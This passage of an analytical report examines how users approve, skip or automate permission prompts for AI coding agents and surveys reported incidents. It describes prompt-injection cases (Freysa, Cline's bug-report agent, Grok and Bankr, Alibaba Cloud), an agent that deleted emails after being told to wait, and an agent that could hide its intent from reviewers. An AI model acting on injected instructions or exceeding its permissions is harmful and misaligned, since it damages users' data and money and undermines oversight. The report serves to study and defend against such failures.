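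The same ambiguity affects *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked finished code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

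Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The vendors updated their agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule out that the extra trust was justified.

### How users avoid prompts

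The steps users take to stop permission prompts are stronger evidence of friction. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have at some point turned on that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Many users also write standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one.

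These rules also affect the approval rate. Once a user has allowed all Python programs, Claude Code no longer asks about them in manual mode, so the 97% covers only the requests that users still see.

Skipping prompts is sometimes reasonable. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends the bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can do little damage, and some of the 25% of sessions presumably ran there. Experienced users may also be overseeing the agent by interrupting it when needed instead of approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

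The small study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) suggests that many people grant permanent permission just to dismiss the prompt. Thirteen of its 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" for this reason, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The ordinary "Always Allow" button gave unrestricted permission for the tool. The study also tested a version that covers only a limited set of actions or resources, so a hasty click grants less access.

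*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security designs, describes the general trade-off: permanent permissions reduce user fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do unchecked. It also found that deployed products most often ask users to approve single commands, usually with very little information. A user may see one line of raw code and have to guess its effect.

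### OpenAI's snapshot and its case against friction

Trębacz and colleagues use a snapshot of Codex at OpenAI to show how many interruptions Auto-review removes. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

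In this snapshot, Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to three, a factor of 240. OpenAI puts the overall reduction at roughly 200-fold. It calls the snapshot illustrative and says the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's configuration. The snapshot doesn't show how safe the arrangement is, because OpenAI didn't report how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or how many of the seven refusals were necessary.

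OpenAI argues that the 720 interruptions would have made users less safe as well as slower. Trębacz and colleagues give three reasons:

- Users switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything.
- Users write overly broad rules. In its internal traffic, OpenAI found a sizable minority of users who allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file let Codex start another copy of itself with the protections off.
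- Users approve commands they don't fully understand, because they are tired or lack the expertise.

On this view, a check's value depends on both what it catches and how often people leave it on. If approval prompts are active in 75% of sessions and dangerous actions are spread evenly over all sessions, even a person who never made a mistake could stop only 75% of them. A software check that ran in every session would do better if it caught more than 75%, as both companies' checks did in most of their own tests.

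The danger is probably not spread evenly across sessions, however. If people mostly skip prompts in disposable environments, the unprotected sessions contain less than their share of the danger, and manual approval does better than this calculation suggests. An automated check makes things much safer for a user who would have turned all protections off, but it may make them less safe for one who read each prompt carefully. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step back for these careful users.

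The argument also supports cutting needless prompts while keeping a person to answer the rest. OpenAI advises companies that see too many routine requests to widen the sandbox slightly, for instance by adding one folder or allowing one test command. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, the best policy on when to ask depended on their assumptions about fatigue. They conclude that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

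### What software practitioners report

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

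Practitioners gave reasons for this in interviews. One said that reading every request defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. A third had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

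People also said that they adjust their attention to the risk. In the survey, 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. Many also had firm limits:

| Kind of access | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full control of the system (root or sudo) | 56.1% |
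| Deletion | 23.4% |

Selective attention of this kind would be a sensible response to hundreds of routine prompts, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and some don't. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

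The survey answers are also self-reported. About 70% of respondents claimed to pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the low refusal rates in experiments. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. A third of respondents admitted becoming less careful, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

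CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Checking the code afterwards can't fully make up for this, because an agent may send out data or change a setting without leaving any trace in the code.

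One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that products let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. They also warn developers of adaptive systems against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may have approved because they were tired or in a hurry.

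### Predicting what a user would allow

That warning applies to a proposal by Wu, Yang and colleagues in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). They asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with other services. Participants could allow or refuse each item once or permanently. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need, and each question came with a warning that the agent might collect too much.

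Participants shared too much far more often than too little. When they believed that unnecessary data was needed, they shared it 78% of the time. When they recognised that it wasn't needed, they still shared it more than a third of the time. No participant made the right choice about every item.

Participants were more cautious about finance than entertainment, giving permanent permission to share data 22.2% of the time for finance and 55.6% for entertainment. They also withheld some highly sensitive data that a task required, such as US Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases. People are therefore somewhat selective about what they approve, although they find it hard to judge what an agent needs.

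Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's choices from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% for its most confident predictions. Such a model could remove most permission questions. But its accuracy measures agreement with what people chose, so a perfectly accurate version would also reproduce their mistakes. The decisions in the study were also hypothetical, and people might be stricter or more careless with their own data.

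### Approvals in reports of file damage

Public bug reports give some idea of how approval fails in practice. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage.

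Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision (some reports had both problems). Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals largely to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. Of the cases where they could tell whether users had recovered from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss.

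Some reports support OpenAI's argument about friction. One person turned off a programming tool's protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In other cases, a sandbox blocked legitimate work, and repeated offers to run the blocked command outside the sandbox led users to disable it.

The reports can't show how much riskier it is to skip prompts, because Zhong and colleagues don't know how many sessions ran with automatic approval and ended without incident. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, which would be unremarkable if about a quarter of all sessions skip prompts, as in Claude Code. That comparison is very rough, since the reports cover 13 products over two years. People are also more likely to report a wiped disk than a small mistake that they quickly reversed.

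User review was also the least common of the three sources of failure the study identified. The model contributed to 168 reports, and the software around it to 218. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose a file system that makes most prompts unnecessary. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer, and the user reviews them together before making them permanent. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, and the file system held the remaining changes for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer interactions with the user and didn't reduce the success rate.

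Only some actions can be undone. Nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it to a stranger, so the proposed file system still requires the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files. The file system also can't reverse payments or emails.

### Longer runs and new defaults

Fewer interruptions also make an agent more useful to customers. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three sets of code changes ready in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m., which it could hardly have done if someone had needed to approve its commands.

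Anthropic also reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more code changes, but it doesn't describe how it made the comparison. Developers who were already more productive may have been the first to adopt auto mode, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality. Some increase is still plausible, because an agent does nothing while it waits for approval.

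At Gusto, a business software company, auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Vorwerck and the company's staff both take this as a sign that the check is useful. However, false alarms alone could produce that figure, since with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one. Gusto's sessions may have been shorter, or the refusals may have been justified, but someone would have to examine the refusals to find out.

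These benefits help explain how quickly automated review became standard. Auto mode was optional when it appeared in March. On August 14, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, except for people who had already set a different default. It also stopped charging subscribers on those plans for the extra computation the check uses. Business administrators got more time to review the change.

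On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code also start in auto mode on every plan when people use them interactively in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

The evidence published with the August announcement concerned only Claude Code, so it doesn't establish how well the check works in other apps. Programmers can often restore a file from version control, but users of other apps may have no such record of what an agent changed. Those users may also be less able to judge a technical prompt, which would strengthen the case for automation.

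### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared the two modes in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

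Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity that Anthropic tested. This is the most direct evidence so far from ordinary use, because it concerns actual harm rather than planted commands.

But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, that would be 100 manual sessions, about six with serious unrequested harm, and 300 auto-mode sessions, about seven with such harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall. Its advantage disappears if the systems flag its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often, and Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

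The users and their tasks could also differ. Auto mode was optional in May and June, so the people who turned it on may have been more experienced or more interested in safety. If users kept manual approval for sensitive work, as Anthropic advises, the agent would have had more chances to damage a live database in manual sessions, even if the approvals worked well. A difference in session length could have the opposite effect, since a longer unattended run gives the agent more chances to do harm.

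It is also unclear how the grading model treated approvals. In a manual session, the user may have read and understood the approval prompt and allowed an action they had not requested. Someone could reasonably call that a deliberate choice, but the comparison may have counted it as unrequested harm. A trial that assigned the default mode at random would remove most of the differences between users and tasks. It would also have to count harm across all sessions, flagged or not.

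### Keeping manual review for high-stakes work

Neither company recommends leaving everything to its automated check. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business and its customers rely on. Its documentation also recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. OpenAI describes Auto-review as a complement to good sandbox design and monitoring, and requests to control other apps on the computer still go directly to the user.

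Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent that deliberately conceals its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent to the reviewer, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. Such an agent could deceive a human approver in the same way, so OpenAI recommends other kinds of monitoring instead of more approval prompts.

The best reason to keep manual review for consequential actions is the harm a mistake could do. A check that misses one dangerous action in ten may be acceptable when the user can restore a file in a minute, but not when the action could delete a customer database. An engineer at Gusto switches away from auto mode for such work and verifies every action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. The head of platform engineering at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode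 not to approve messages to other people.

Both chose a small set of actions that they cared about, whereas in ordinary manual mode a dangerous command appears among dozens of harmless ones. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar principle for its own staff in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*: low-risk actions should proceed without friction, and higher-risk actions should stop for review. Auto-review handles requests to leave the sandbox, so a person doesn't always do the review.

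A user who starts a harmless task in auto mode may forget to switch modes when the agent reaches a live system. Claude Code lets users and companies write rules that require approval before the agent uses particular tools. These rules apply in every mode, even when the user has bypassed other permissions. A company can therefore require approval for each deployment while letting the agent run tests all night, if it knows in advance which tools can do serious harm.

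## Reported incidents

In most of the best-documented incidents involving AI agents, nobody had set up a rule requiring approval for payments or deployments, or a check that should have done the same job had stopped working. The cases range from a prank in 2023 to thefts in 2026, with losses from nothing to well over $100,000.

### Agents talked into bad deals

In 2023, pranksters found that the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website would do much more than discuss cars, and one of them got it to agree to sell a car for $1. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, had designed it to stick to car shopping, but that restriction doesn't rule out discussing a car's price. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that the agreement was not legally binding and that no car changed hands. The dealer lost nothing because the chatbot could not commit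 it to a sale.

Fullpath shut down the chatbot on that site and released an update that bans users who try such tricks. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, it claimed that the chatbot had thwarted all of the more than 3,000 attempts to hack it that weekend. Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused, though the screenshots that spread online left out these failed attempts. Fullpath's count must have left out some successful attempts, including the $1 agreement, and the company seems to have meant mainly that nobody obtained the dealer's data.

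In the Freysa contest of November 2024, players paid to send messages to an AI agent that held a pool of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to release it. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts. The last attempt succeeded by misleading the agent about the purpose of its payment function, and the agent paid out $47,316.

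The agent's instructions were the only check described, and the agent could make the payment itself. One of 482 attempts succeeded, a rate of about 0.2%. That would be an excellent result in a test of prompt injection, but here a single success was enough to lose the whole pool. The players had good reason to keep trying. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, so the winning message cost roughly $420. Most of the fees went into the prize, so the money came largely from people who had agreed to risk it. A payout was a possible outcome of the game, so the organisers had no failure to fix. Alchemy's *Freysa* describes later rounds with prize pools of six and seven figures.

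In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop selling real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The customers were Anthropic staff, who talked the agent into discount codes and lower prices. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The shop lost money, most steeply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. The agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, but it could set prices itself, and Anthropic describes no limit in the software on how much it could give away.

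For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item and made it research prices before quoting them. It also added a second agent as "CEO" to approve financial decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, the CEO tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them.

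Anthropic attributes the CEO's poor performance partly to its running on the same model as the shopkeeper, which gave it many of the same blind spots. It credits much more of the improvement to the required procedures than to the CEO. Staff had also grown tired of pressing for deals, so better checks don't fully explain the fall in discounts. Throughout the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase.

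### Instructions in emails and bug reports

In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI a work email meant to make ChatGPT find an employee's name and address and send them to an outside site. OpenAI reports only tests of the attack and names no victim. The first check, the model's own training, failed in half of those tests.

OpenAI's safeguard, which includes its check on links, applies to what the agent sends out. If the outgoing data contains information from the conversation, the software blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI doesn't report how well this safeguard works against the 2025 email. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses to carry them out.

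In December 2025, Cline, which makes a programming agent, set up an agent based on Claude to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on its GitHub page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent could run shell commands, so a malicious report could make it run an outsider's code. The agent had only read access to the source code, but it shared some storage with the system that publishes new versions, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials.

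Somebody took those credentials on January 27, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). On February 17, an unauthorised party used one of them to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package more than once. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no sign that anyone had taken users' data, but an attacker could have used the same access to distribute much more harmful software.

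The agent could go from reading the bug report to running commands without an approval step, but ordinary mistakes also contributed. The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, and Cline did nothing until he published it on February 9. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong credential, leaving the exposed one active. If the January 27 date is right, Cline could have prevented the theft by acting on Khan's report in the 26 days before then. Deleting the right credential in February would still have prevented the altered release.

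Cline has since replaced its long-lived publishing credentials and now tests that revoked credentials no longer work. Any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell access. Cline concluded that giving shell access to a model that reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user that access. David C relayed a similar rule, that a model's privileges should be lowered to those of whoever wrote the text it reads.

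An injection can also come from a company the user already deals with. In December 2026, a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was responding to ordinary queries with instructions for his AI agent. The instructions were to provide his login name, his computer's public internet address, the agent's task and its operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent them to counter suspected automated abuse.

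The developer did not supply any of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. He noted that his queries did not require it. An intent check is supposed to make the same comparison between what is requested and what the user's task needs. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the responses carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The company promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts and to use countermeasures only where it has conclusive evidence of malicious use.

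### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost emails to an AI agent that no attacker had manipulated. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that OpenClaw deleted hundreds of messages anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on to shut down its processes.

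The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its earlier conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction when it did. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. Before the incident she had removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she thought she might have missed one.

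Yue's request to be asked first was only a sentence in the agent's prompt, and the agent could delete emails with or without it. Yan cites the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late. If the deletion function itself had required confirmation, as functions in Amazon's Bedrock can, the agent would have needed it even after losing the sentence. Yue wanted only suggestions, so a mailbox connection that could read but not delete emails would also have been enough for the task.

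Afterwards, the agent apologised and saved a hard rule in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. The rule may make a repeat less likely, but it is still text, and it works only if the model reads and follows it. Yue called her trust in the arrangement a "rookie mistake".

### Criminal use in 2026

The clearest theft by prompt injection took place in May 2026 and involved two agents. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. Bankr carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted there and automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. An attacker manipulated Grok into posting a transfer instruction, and Bankr carried it out. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the value of the stolen tokens at about $174,000 at the time, while OECD's *AI Prompt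 Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000–$200,000.

The instruction passed Bankr's remaining check because it came from the account that controlled the wallet. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored posts from Grok for this reason, but the developers dropped that safeguard when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since restored a stricter version of the safeguard and added optional controls, including a setting that stops replies on X from triggering any action.

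According to Bankr, about 80% of the money has come back. A group representing the token's community disputes Bankr's account and calls the incident outright theft. The group says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

Criminals abused Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram, which could send password reset links to users who had lost access to their accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system should have checked that the email address a person gave matched the one on the account. It didn't because of a bug, so strangers could get reset links for other people's accounts. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and shows that the breach began on April 17 and Meta discovered it on May 31. Meta's letter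 describes its counts as an upper bound because some people who used the links may have been the real owners.

The intruders briefly defaced the Obama White House's account with pro-Iranian images. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they also claimed to have taken short account names, which collectors prize, with a total resale value of over $500,000. Criminals reportedly sold some of the accounts, according to SecurityWeek.

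Whether this was prompt injection is debatable, because the intruders asked the assistant to do something it was built to do. Meta says that the tool worked as intended and that the fault lay in separate code. A model better at spotting manipulation might have refused some of the requests, but a working check that compared two email addresses would have blocked every request that gave the wrong one. Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, protected the accounts that used it because it didn't depend on the assistant or the faulty check.

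Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the links and said it would fix the address check before bringing the tool back. It may have first announced that the problem was solved too early, since The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued for a day afterwards.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were also developing tools for using indirect injection against AI agents. This is evidence of intent and investment, but not of how many attacks have worked. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* found that Cline's intruder had also broken into a project that a software company had set up for security researchers to test, and concluded that the evidence fits a research demonstration better than a malicious campaign. However, the people who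 received unwanted software had not agreed to take part in a demonstration.

### How common such failures are

One confirmed case proves that a failure is possible. Yue's shows that an agent told to ask first doesn't always ask. But estimating how often the failure happens also requires knowing how many times agents did similar work without trouble. Ten known thefts would be alarming if agents had made 10,000 payments but reassuring if they had made a billion. Bankr, Meta and Cline published no such totals.

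The number of published cases depends heavily on who is looking for them. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that, within about ten days in July, published ways to break AI agents. In the same month, SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reported a finding by Rein Security about an unnamed major retailer. The article described what attackers could do and did not report any known attack.

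Security firms win customers by publishing successful break-ins, and gain little from reporting that an attack failed. They also have good reason to test well-known products. A rise in disclosures may therefore mean that agents have become less safe, or only that more researchers are testing them. Individual findings can still be correct and urgent, as Khan's warning to Cline was.

Developers also publish their own demonstrations. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a browser agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI's automated attacker produced the case, and OpenAI used it to train a more resistant model. A reader without that context could easily mistake the story for a real incident.

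Other failures are probably missing from the record. Most participants in HAT-Lab didn't notice that an agent had been turned against them, and users can't report a failure they haven't noticed. Companies may also keep quiet about the failures they find. The failures that become public tend to be hard to hide. Meta had to notify state authorities, cryptocurrency transfers are visible to anyone, and Cline's altered release sat in a public registry. A personal assistant that sends one user's bank statement to a stranger leaves no such public trace.

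Publicity also depends on who the victim is. Fortune (2026) describes Yue as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. Her job in AI safety had a lot to do with that. Someone in another profession might have lost just as many emails without any newspaper mentioning it.

Records of the same incident can differ, even when the case is famous. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) states, in a summary labelled as AI-generated, that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* states in its headline that the agent reportedly "tried to" delete them. Anyone who counts entries in such databases without reading the original accounts may count an attempted deletion as an actual one, or count the same event twice.

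Case reports are even less informative about how often checks succeed. When a user refuses a suspicious payment or a classifier blocks a deletion, there is usually no harm to report. The Alibaba Cloud case is unusual because it made the news even though the developer handed over nothing.
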